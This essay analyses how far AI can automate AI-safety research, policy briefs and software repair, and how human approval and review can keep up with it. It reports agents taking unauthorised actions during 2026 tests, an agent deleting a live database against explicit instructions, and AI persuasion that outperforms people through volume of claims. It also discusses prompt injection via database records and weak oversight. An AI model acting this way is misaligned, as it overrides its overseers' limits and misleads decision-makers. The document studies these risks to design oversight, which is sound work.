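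One commenter distinguished speeding up research from deferring to AI. They suggested that agents that can finish week-long machine learning tasks but have no interesting ideas might still make safety work 5 to 10 times faster, if they were cheap and quick enough. Another replied that this requires such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work, and that solving alignment depends on people understanding intelligence deeply.

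### Sorting the subtasks

| Subtask | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy | What has done it so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | High for whether the code runs, medium for whether the experiment is sound | Medium | Medium | Agents with general models |
| Optimising a metric | High for the score, medium for whether gains carry over | Low | Medium | Agents with general models |
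| Inventing a metric | Low | High | Low | People, with general models writing tests for behaviours that people specify |
| Proving | High | Low | Low | Specialised and general models |
| Defining | Low | High | Low | People |
| Choosing directions | Low | High | Low | People; agents suggest reasonable ideas but give up on them too early |

Every agent in the two Anthropic studies and in Kirgis and colleagues' study used a general model, and none of the studies compared general and specialised models given the same budget. Proving is the subtask where specialised systems have the best record, as Google DeepMind showed at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad. There seems to be no comparable system for inventing metrics, writing definitions or choosing research directions. Training one would be difficult, because few examples come with a reliable judgement of whether the choice was good.

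Experiments get a medium grade for autonomy because agents need some freedom but can wait for approval. In early runs, Wen and colleagues' agents did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they chose what to do next. But in the second study, another AI had to approve the code for each method before training began, and the agents still succeeded. A person could have given that approval, though reading the code for 1,601 methods would have taken a long time.

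Optimising a metric is the most promising task on which to try a more specialised system. The agents often settled on one family of methods for each failure, so much of their work was refining a known recipe. Wen and colleagues considered a simpler evolutionary search, which keeps and alters the ideas that score well, but preferred agents because an agent can read the training logs and repair a good idea that failed for a trivial reason. A fair test would start both methods from the same published recipes with the same budget, and compare their results on benchmarks neither had seen.

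## Policy analysis

Suppose a state legislature wants to know whether to require independent audits of large AI developers. A policy analyst's brief on the question would draw on law, accounting, computer security and politics. The brief would have at least six parts, and a reader could check some of them in an afternoon, but nobody would find out for years whether its advice was good.

| Part of the brief | Checker | Delay |
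|---|---|---|
| Finding and comparing laws | A lawyer who reads the cited provisions | Minutes for each provision, much longer for missing ones |
| Extracting facts | A reader who compares each claim with its source | Minutes for a citation, sometimes hours for a claim that combines sources |
| Estimating costs | Invoices and company accounts | A year or more after the law takes effect |
| Predicting how firms respond | What the firms later do | Years, often without a comparison case |
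| Weighing values | No outside test | No result would settle it |
| Recommending | The law's effects, judged by the chosen values | Years, if ever |

### Finding and comparing laws

The analyst would start by finding out what other states already require. The best evidence on how well AI does this comes from unemployment insurance. Teams of federal attorneys spend over six months compiling a comparison of the states' laws, which researchers can use as an answer key. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools against it on 1,647 yes-or-no questions.

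The most accurate tool was STARA, which attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model judges its relevance. It got 83% of the answers right, compared with 64% for LexisNexis's tool and 58% for Westlaw's. The researchers then reviewed 181 cases where STARA had reported a provision that the attorneys hadn't listed. In 135 of them, the attorneys had missed a real provision. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

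Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, and they didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. The correction would probably have helped Westlaw's tool much less, because only 5 of the 47 apparent false alarms they checked from it were real laws. All three tools are specialised systems, so the results are more useful for deciding how to design one than whether to specialise. STARA also ran for days, whereas the commercial tools' vendors promise answers in minutes.

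As with software flaws, omissions are harder to catch than false alarms. Even after the correction, STARA missed about one in nine provisions. A third of the misses came from two questions. On one of them, states described similar rules in such different words that a keyword filter probably removed some before they reached the language model. Laws on AI audits are much newer than unemployment insurance laws, so their wording may vary even more.

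Performance also varies by state. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025), an earlier study of the same laws, reports scores from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas, where 1 is perfect. In that study, the search software put the right provision among its top five results 93% of the time, but the language model's citation was right only 77% of the time.

### Extracting facts

Checking that a source exists takes a minute or two, yet governments have repeatedly published documents without doing it. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 because AI had invented at least 6 of its 67 sources. In a report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. The consulting firm Deloitte had to correct reports for governments in Australia and Canada.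 *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) states that the Canadian report attached real researchers' names to fake studies. Because people can skip even a quick check, a legislature would do well to have software test every citation automatically.

A cited source may be real and still not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises tests of AI systems that search the web and write long reports. On one benchmark, the cited page supported the claim between 78% and 94% of the time, depending on the system. On another, which used tasks from real users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

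*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors to particular agents in three of these systems. Most agents made many mistakes, but those that summarised a single document did not. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the agent that coordinated the others. This suggests that AI can already extract facts from one document at a time fairly reliably, and that reviewers should concentrate on the step where an agent combines those facts.

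Reviewers find that step difficult as well. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI research reports on their own subjects. The researchers had hidden claims with known answers among the rest, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. About four in five of the hidden claims contained a deliberate error, so even if the specialists wrongly rejected every true one, they must have accepted about a quarter of the false ones.

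The same specialists did much better when AI agents disputed the recorded verdicts and gave them evidence to judge. After four rounds, their accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. AI can therefore improve the checking as well as the writing, but checking remains slow because verifying one claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

In trials of whole evidence reviews, AI has saved some time. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two junior researchers who reviewed the same question for the UK government, one with AI tools and one without. The researcher with AI took 23% less time, but their first draft needed more revision. Each researcher chose about 20 credible studies, and only four appeared on both lists. With only one person on each side, it's impossible to tell how much of that difference came from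 the AI. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 19 evidence products for the UK Foreign Office and found the tools of limited use for complex questions.

Both trials used tools from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models make fewer mistakes. Artificial Analysis (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. That rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which is much lower but still too high for anyone to rely on the model's confidence.

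### Costs, reactions and values

The total cost of the audits is roughly the cost per firm, which is the auditor's fee plus the cost of staff time, multiplied by the number of firms. Anyone can check the multiplication, but the inputs depend on guesses about work nobody has done yet.

Finance gives some idea of how much professionals disagree about such inputs. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) compares pairs of valuations by analysts. Their figures for the risk-free interest rate, which they can largely read off the market, were close enough to count as a match in 66% of pairs. The share was 47% for next year's revenue and 13% for the cost of capital, which depends on many judgements. An AI system that disagreed with one analyst's estimate might therefore be no worse than a second analyst.

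Predicting how firms will respond to a state law is harder. They might comply, restructure to fall outside the law, or stop offering their best models in the state. Researchers can later observe what firms did, but not what they would have done without the law, so they often compare a state that passed a law with a similar one that didn't. That works poorly here because a developer that sells the same model everywhere may change it for every state at once.

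The law's effect on safety could stay unknown even longer. Suppose that audits cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without an incident is then:

- 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% without audits
- 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% with audits

Ten years without an incident would be only 1.1 times as likely with audits as without them, so the legislature would learn almost nothing from such a period about whether the law had worked.

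Some of the remaining reasoning is easy to check once people accept the estimates. If the audits cost $20 million a year and reduce the annual risk of an incident by one percentage point, they pay for themselves if an incident would do more than $2 billion of damage. But the legislature must also decide whether to express deaths in dollars and how much to care about people in other states who benefit without paying, and no measurement could show that it had chosen wrongly.

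### How far expert graders agree

When nobody can wait for the outcome, experts usually judge the work. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average.

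Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really was better, that nobody declared a tie, and that the graders made mistakes independently. If each grader picked the better piece with probability a, they would agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

This equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82, so each grader would be wrong nearly one time in five. Graders who shared a bias could agree more often and still be less accurate.

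Expert agreement can be much lower when the criteria are vaguer. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For ideas based on language technology, the experts reached 0.48 on market size but −0.23 on whether there was a real need for the product. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the correlation between automated and human scores on open-ended business cases was 0.54, close to the agreement among the human graders. An AI grader may therefore be about as good as another expert, but that isn't enough to make a recommendation verifiable.

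Scoring a report's analysis and presentation separately can help, because a grader who only says which report is better could be rewarding either quality. Artificial Analysis scores them separately in AA-Briefcase, a test based on projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on analysis but worse on presentation.

### A persuasive brief can be wrong

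Grading by approval can also reward persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a UK policy before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. On a 100-point scale, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

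AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05.

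The participants were members of the public who talked for about 14 minutes, and officials with expert staff might be harder to mislead. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, but a legislature may vote within days of reading a brief.

In the acceptance formula, persuasion raises both s and f, because officials accept more of the right recommendations and more of the wrong ones. Suppose half of an analyst's recommendations are right, and officials accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. An accepted recommendation then has a 67% chance of being right. If more persuasive writing raises those acceptance rates to 95% and 80%, officials accept far more recommendations overall, but the chance that an accepted one is right falls to 54%.

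A page limit might reduce this problem, since AI lost its advantage when it had to be as brief as a person. Someone would still have to check the remaining claims, because a shorter text can also contain false ones.

### Human analysts have the same fault

Lobbyists and consultants also try to persuade officials, who have never had a reliable defence against them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that human persuaders, like AI models, tended to be more persuasive when they made more claims, and that some AI models were more accurate than the people. The attorneys who compiled the unemployment laws missed 135 provisions that STARA found. A legislature should therefore compare an AI brief with the one it would otherwise have read, which may also be inaccurate or incomplete.

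This is a good reply, but few studies make that comparison fairly. A fair test would give human analysts and an AI system the same question, sources, budget and page limit, and let the analysts use their normal review process. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each brief would check a random sample of claims and look for missing laws, instead of only saying which brief they preferred. The questions could cover laws already passed elsewhere whose early effects are known but don't appear in the AI's training data or the sources. The test should also count the reviewers' time, because a brief that costs little to produce may take a week to check. And it should cover many briefs, because those written with the same model may share errors that analysts at a university, a company and a union would not.

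### Which parts AI could do

Researchers have started to build specialised models for policy work. *PolicyLLM* (2026) describes one that combines three expert models to understand existing policies. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, 2025) describes fine-tuning three open general models to turn a scientific paper into a policy brief. Two common automatic scores didn't reflect the quality of the briefs, so the project used a language model to judge them. *POLIS-Bench* (2025) points out that policy analysis also involves weighing trade-offs and competing values, which other specialised benchmarks don't test well.

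| Subtask | Verifiability | Breadth | Required autonomy | What could do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and comparing laws | High for a cited provision, low for omissions | Low | Low | Specialised systems with general models, plus a lawyer |
| Extracting facts | High for one source, low for claims that combine several | Medium | Low | General models, with automatic citation checks and human review |
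| Estimating costs | High for the arithmetic, low for the assumptions | Medium | Low | People, with AI doing the calculations and testing other assumptions |
| Predicting how firms respond | Low | High | Low | People, with advice from general models |
| Weighing values | Low | High | Low | Elected officials; AI can show which choices change the answer |
| Recommending | Low | High | Low | Officials, with advice from people and AI |

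The breadth grades are again judgements. An answer-only system could attempt every part, since each produces text for somebody to read. A legislature could tell whether the system had done well only on the first two parts and the arithmetic in the third. The last three parts are as broad and hard to check as any work in AI safety. Weighing values is harder than the usual fuzzy task because even a perfect forecast would leave the choice open.

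A legislature could write the law so that some of the other judgements are easier to check. If the audit requirement expired after three years unless renewed, and firms had to publish what they spent on it, the next analyst could work from real costs and reactions. Three years would still be too short to show whether the audits had prevented a rare disaster.

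## Whether answering questions is enough

A system that only writes can attempt a whole policy brief, but repairing software and running experiments take many steps, each of which may depend on the result of the last. If a model does this work much better when it chooses the steps itself, then restricting models to answering questions, as in Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, would sacrifice a lot of useful work.

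### Four arrangements

Suppose a company wants AI to repair a security flaw. It could use a model in four ways.

- **Single answer:** the model reads the faulty code and returns a new version, and a programmer does the rest.
- **Fixed workflow:** ordinary software calls the model in a set order, for example to find the faulty lines and then write a repair, and runs the tests. The model never decides what happens next.
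- **Agent in a closed environment:** the model decides what to do next, such as opening another file or trying another test, but it works on a copy of the program and can't reach anything else.
- **Agent with outside access:** the model can also change the live software, send emails or spend money.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) distinguishes workflows, which follow a plan written by a developer, from autonomous agents, which receive a goal and make their own plan. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends workflows when developers know the subtasks in advance, and agents when the subtasks depend on the results of earlier steps.

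An agent in a closed environment may take hundreds of actions, but as with an answer-only system, only its final output reaches anyone.

### The same model with and without freedom

In 2024, agents had no clear advantage over workflows. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presented a workflow that locates a fault, writes a repair and checks it. The workflow solved 32% of a set of real software problems, more than any open-source agent at the time, at $0.70 each. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) still found a fixed workflow in first place on a related test, with 75.2%, although other designs came close.

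Weaker models may need a fixed plan more than stronger ones do. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a small programming model that solved 19.2% of problems in the fixed Agentless workflow but only 11.2% as an agent. Its developers expected agents to overtake workflows as models improved.

Evidence from security repair mostly supports that prediction. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) compares Agentless with several agents on flaws in software from the language-model ecosystem. Each cell gives the share of flaws repaired and the average cost of a successful repair.

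| Model | Agentless (workflow, 50 flaws) | AutoCodeRover (agent, same 50) | OpenHands (agent, 75 flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18%, $2.87 | 20%, $1.53 | 17%, $4.12 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 24%, $2.32 | 44%, $1.04 | 56%, $0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40%, $0.09 | 34%, $0.12 | 60%, $0.05 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24%, $0.13 | 26%, $0.26 | 52%, $0.09 |

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the Agentless workflow and the agents did about equally well. With the three newer models, OpenHands repaired a larger share of the flaws than Agentless and cost less per successful repair. OpenHands had 25 extra flaws to repair, which could account for most or all of the difference with two of these models. They can't explain the whole gap with GPT-5.2-Codex, because even if OpenHands repaired all 25, it must also have repaired at least 17 of the other 50, compared with 12 for Agentless.

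GPT-5.2-Codex was the only model with which AutoCodeRover was much better than the workflow, so an agent's design matters as well as its model. In one test in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks at $4.66 per task with one set of agent software, and 52% at $19.94 with another. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), the best software for one model may not be the best for another. A single comparison between a workflow and an agent is therefore weak evidence about workflows and agents in general.

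Single answers do much worse than agents at repairing software. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, gave Claude Sonnet 4 100 flaws in Python programs and told it which lines the human developers had changed. In a single answer, it correctly repaired 4 flaws at 5 cents per attempt. Three agents using the same model, without internet access, repaired 22, 29 and 41, and the best cost $1.32 per attempt. Single answers were therefore cheaper per correct repair, at $1.25 compared with $3.22 for the best agent, but they left 96 flaws unrepaired.

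The agents could run the tests, whereas the model giving single answers never received the results. A fixed workflow could supply some of that information. In *VulnResolver* (2026), a workflow modelled on Agentless resolved 48.8% of security issues at about 3 cents each. Adding two agents raised the share to 75.0% and the cost to about 7 cents. The workflow alone therefore resolved about two-thirds as many issues as the full system.

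Agents have also done better at repairing research code. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, put errors into the code of five published studies to make 130 test cases. A repair counted only if the code reproduced the original results. The model Qwen3-Coder succeeded in 53% to 55% of cases, depending on the type of error, when a script ran the code and returned the error messages up to five times. The same model succeeded in 69% to 82% of cases with one agent program and 82% to 96% with another.

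The better agent's advantage was largest on simple errors, such as wrong file paths and missing packages. The script might have closed some of that gap if it had also given the model a list of the available files. The agents also had up to 20 minutes per case instead of a fixed number of attempts, so the budgets weren't equal. Shah and colleagues don't compare the costs.

Workflows do better when people know the steps in advance. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 19 tasks that included medical calculations, tax rules and planning meetings.

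| Arrangement | Average score | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 47% | $0.44 |
| Fixed workflow | 64% | $0.70 |
| Agent | 56% | $1.66 |

The agent beat the workflow on only 7 of the 19 tasks. Better prompts raised the average for single answers to 56%, the same as the agent's. But people built and refined the workflows by hand as part of a project that took about six weeks, so one benefit of using an agent is avoiding the work of designing a procedure.

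A stronger model can do some of that design work. On eight of the tasks, the best set of workflows that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote averaged 76%, compared with 55% for the hand-built ones. The 76% is probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best version of each workflow and to score it. Three of the tasks needed no language model once Gemini had written a program for them. People can read such a program before it runs, so a system may need a capable model during design without giving any model freedom in daily use.

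These results support Gwern's argument that systems which can act do better, at least on repairs where each attempt gives useful feedback. But the agents in the studies by Bui and colleagues and Shah and colleagues gained their advantage by working on copies of the software, so the results don't show that agents need access to live systems. They also provide little evidence about long projects, since the slowest agent in *Vul4Py* averaged 96 minutes per flaw, whereas alignment research can take months. A workflow may do much worse over months, because nobody can plan most of the steps in advance.

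### Approving 200 steps, or ten

People can let an agent act and still approve what it does. If a task has 200 steps and each approval takes five minutes, approving every step takes nearly 17 hours. If a person approves only the ten steps with serious consequences, the approvals take 50 minutes.

This assumes that the person is always available. If n is the number of approvals, w the wait for a reviewer and r the time each review takes, the total delay is:

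n × (w + r)

If each request also waits half an hour, 200 approvals take about 117 hours and ten take just under six.

Someone has to decide in advance which steps need approval, because an agent that made this choice itself could leave out a harmful one. The list might include deleting data, spending money, and sending anything outside the environment. Requiring approval for these steps won't prevent harm that builds up from many small steps that aren't on the list.

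A closed environment can reduce the approvals to one. The agent takes its 200 steps on a copy, and a programmer reviews the finished patch. This works only if the environment really is closed and the programmer can judge the patch without checking every step.

Another option is to batch the approvals. If a reviewer handles 20 requests in one sitting, the agent waits once instead of 20 times, though each review still takes as long. Batching works well for similar requests that don't depend on each other, such as 20 patches that come with their test results. It doesn't work if the agent needs the result of one step before it can choose the next.

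Approval can become a formality when there are many actions to approve. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) cites research showing that people, including experts, become less careful when they supervise a usually reliable machine. He predicts that at high volume, checking a sample of a well-limited system's actions would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every action. He hasn't tested this hypothesis.

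Whether he is right depends on how well people choose what to check. Suppose a hurried reviewer reviews all 200 steps and catches a harmful one 20% of the time, while a careful reviewer checks only ten and catches 90% of the harmful steps among them. The careful reviewer does better if those ten include the harmful step more than 22% of the time (0.2 / 0.9).

A reviewer who has never rejected any of an agent's steps may be missing faults. If 1% of the steps are wrong and the reviewer has approved 1,000 in a row, the chance that all 1,000 were sound is about 1 in 23,000. Ghanem recommends planting known faults to measure how many the reviewer catches.

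### When to let a system act

A wrong answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, but a wrong action can do harm immediately. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) therefore counts harmful side effects, such as an email to the wrong person, as well as completed tasks. The best of the 24 models it tested still failed one office task in 40, though not every failure would cause harm.

In 2026, agents from several laboratories took unauthorised actions on real systems during tests. Developers therefore can't assume an agent will stay within its permissions just because it is being tested.

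Ghanem proposes limiting automation according to five properties of an action:

- consequence, meaning how much harm a wrong action would do
- reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo it, and how quickly
- time pressure, meaning how urgent the decision is compared with the time a competent person needs to review it
- verifiability, meaning whether a checker independent of the acting model can test the result
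- adversarial exposure, meaning whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the AI system itself.

These properties determine the most freedom a system may have.

| Most freedom allowed | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Act alone | Minor consequences, easy to undo, easy to verify, and low exposure |
| Act within limits set in advance, with a person able to stop it | Too urgent for review, and either easy to undo or easy to verify; or only one condition for acting alone is missing |
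| Act after approval | Serious consequences or hard to undo, with enough time for review |
| Advise only | Hard to verify, with serious consequences or high exposure |

People always decide on changes to the limits and the system's requirements. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important property. He describes an agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to leave it unchanged. The company recovered the data from a saved copy, so being able to undo the action helped more than the instruction.

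The rule treats work as verifiable only if the checker's mistakes are sufficiently independent of the acting model's. Ghanem measures this with a ratio:

ρ = share of outputs that are wrong and pass the check / (share of outputs that are wrong × share of separately planted errors that the checker misses)

Suppose 10% of a model's patches are wrong and the checker misses 20% of planted errors. If the mistakes were independent, about 2% of all patches would be both wrong and accepted. ρ is 3 if the real figure is 6%. The checker is then three times as likely to miss the model's own errors as planted ones. Using a second copy of the same model as the checker would therefore do little to justify giving the model more freedom.

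Here is how the rule applies to three tasks from earlier sections.

| | Running a fuzzer on an isolated copy | Installing a patch on hospital equipment | Deciding how a city responds to a sewage alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | High | High |
| Reversibility | High | Low | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Low | Medium |
| Verifiability | High | Medium | Low |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | Medium | Medium |
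| Most freedom allowed | Act alone | Act after approval | Advise only |

The grades are judgements, except for the fuzzer's, which Ghanem gives as an example of a system that may act alone. If the hospital could try the patch on a few devices and restore the old version automatically, the system could install the patch within limits set in advance. The sewage alert meets the conditions for both approval and advice, so the table uses the stricter grade.

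The rule is a useful checklist, but Ghanem reports no experiment showing that it prevents harm. He leaves each organisation to decide what counts as high or low, so a company in a hurry could grade its own system generously. He also wrote the rule for software security, so applying it to public health extends it beyond its original purpose.

### Tasks that can't wait

Responding to a live attack is the clearest case of safety work that requires action. If a computer is sending stolen data to an attacker, a system that only recommends disconnecting it may be too slow. A person can still decide in advance which computers the system may disconnect and for how long, then review its actions.

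Such a system doesn't have to be a general agent. A simple program can block an address that has tried 1,000 passwords in a minute. An attacker might trick it into blocking real users, so the block should expire automatically. A general model may help with attacks that nobody wrote a rule for, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Patching and alignment experiments require action in a weaker sense. Agents do them better when they can run code and respond to the result, but they can work on copies in an environment where people control what leaves. Collecting sewage samples and running vaccine trials also involve action, but people and laboratory machines can do that work.

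For many other tasks, an agent is mainly a convenience. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compares an agent with an ordinary script for collecting patient reports from a healthcare website. They were equally reliable, but the agent took 207 seconds per patient, compared with 16 for the script, and cost about six times as much. The agent might be worth the extra cost if the website changed often, but the experiment didn't fully test this.

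Vague instructions can also give an agent more freedom than it can use well. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an agent did the same 12 tasks with either brief or detailed instructions. It met more of the requirements with detailed instructions, at about the same cost.

In the sewage example, Birch's system emails hospitals when it detects something suspicious. It could instead draft the email for a virologist to send. That might delay the warning by a few minutes, or until morning if nobody is on duty, but a new virus usually takes days to spread. The laboratory would still get most of the benefit of the general model, and a hostile instruction hidden in a database record could no longer trigger a false alarm to forty hospitals unless the virologist sent it.

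## Whether people can do the work that is left

In every field so far, people still do some of the work. Whether they can do it in time depends on how much there is and how much new judging the automated part requires.

### The limit on the speed-up

Suppose people do a share r of a project that no machine can take over, and AI makes the rest k times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of:

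1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

As k grows, this approaches 1/r, the limit from Amdahl's law. If r is 0.2, making the automated work 10 times faster makes the whole project 3.6 times faster, and making the automated work 100 times faster makes the project 4.8 times faster. Even if the automated work becomes instant, the project can't become more than five times faster.

This assumes that the human part stays the same size, but automation can enlarge it, because someone has to judge what the machines produce. Imagine a team that spends 100 days on ten experiments: 80 days running them and 20 days judging the results. If AI runs experiments instantly, the team can judge 50 of them in 100 days, which is the fivefold gain. But the team didn't design these experiments, so each might take three days to judge instead of two. The team could then judge only 33. If AI's experiments are also half as likely to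 be useful, the team gets useful results only 1.7 times as fast as before. In general, the limit becomes:

y / (g × r)

Here g is the time each output takes to judge and y is the share of outputs that are useful, both relative to before. Tools that help people judge outputs reduce g, and better filtering raises y.

Hiring more people also raises the limit, provided they can divide up the work. Ten reviewers can judge ten experiments at once, but they can't judge a model's overall safety ten times as fast as one person.

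### Code review at one company

Some of the best data on this come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal ten months later, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

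| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Total changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| People reviewing changes (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, and the load on each reviewer about doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Careful review therefore grew only about as fast as the number of reviewers. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold in the year from early 2025.

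Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards. Either the lighter review was good enough or the damage takes longer to appear, so He and colleagues can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. A software company can often accept that uncertainty because it can repair mistakes later, but an AI developer can't accept it when deciding whether to release a model that might be scheming.

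AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get through human review than other changes of similar size by the same developer. He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds. Neither figure measures how long reviewers worked, so both are only weak evidence that g is above 1.

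*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-written code changes in a large set from the code-sharing site GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that did happen. AI companies may be heading the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

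### Reports that take hours to judge

A company can slow down its own developers, but anyone can send a security report to an open-source project. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, wrote in *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026 that the project had received 18 reports in 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months. It received about ten a day during one week in October.

Until early 2026, the main problem with vulnerability reports was AI-written nonsense, which led curl to stop paying for reports in February. Most reports since the spring have been accurate, but this hasn't made the work easier. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer. The repair is usually quick. If a report takes four hours on average, ten a day would keep five people busy full-time.

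The load also depends on how many reports a maintainer must read to find one real vulnerability. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of confirmed reports at 15% to 16%, or one in six or seven. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team confirmed five of them (about 11%), one fewer than in VulnCheck's partial count. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about.

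AISLE (2026) reports that 24 of the 29 findings it sent curl in August became published vulnerabilities over the next two releases. That is about 1.2 findings per vulnerability, compared with nine for Anthropic's scanner. The figures come from a press release, but it also quotes Stenberg praising the findings and the skilled people who back up AISLE's system. Those people presumably did some of the judging that curl's maintainers would otherwise have done, so the better filtering may have saved less human time overall than the figures suggest.

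### Checking 722 manuscripts

Mathematics ought to be easier to check than most research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), each selected result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

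About 42% of the main results had a version that the proof assistant Lean could check. People have to check the other proofs and the formal definitions, and decide whether each result is new and important. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 372 groups, the collection would take about 15 years of full-time work. The computing time comes to about 1,100 hours at the average rate.

Two weeks may be optimistic, because major results usually take months or years to review, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the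 release had not endorsed the findings.

Mathematicians can leave a doubtful proof unread for years without hurting anyone. But safety researchers who have many doubtful results before a model's release would have to check them, delay the release, or rely on unchecked work.

### How many people there are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, up from the same author's estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. The 2025 count is probably too low, because a reader pointed out that it leaves out dozens of organisations. It also excludes mathematicians, security engineers and others who could review parts of the work. But it is the right order of magnitude for people who do this work for a living. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts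 Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Reviewers can keep up as long as:

q × t ≤ n × h

Here q is the number of outputs that need judging each week, t is the hours each one takes, n is the number of reviewers, and h is the hours each reviewer can spare. The Russian experiment with almost 1,000 agents produced 78 studies a week. If each study took 16 hours to review properly, 600 researchers spending half of a 40-hour week on reviews could handle nine such projects but not ten. A large AI company could run ten by itself.

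In August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of activity for each human workday. Time for checking was already tight, since a researcher who did nothing else would have had about two and a half hours for each agent workday. At 50 to 1, they would have less than ten minutes.

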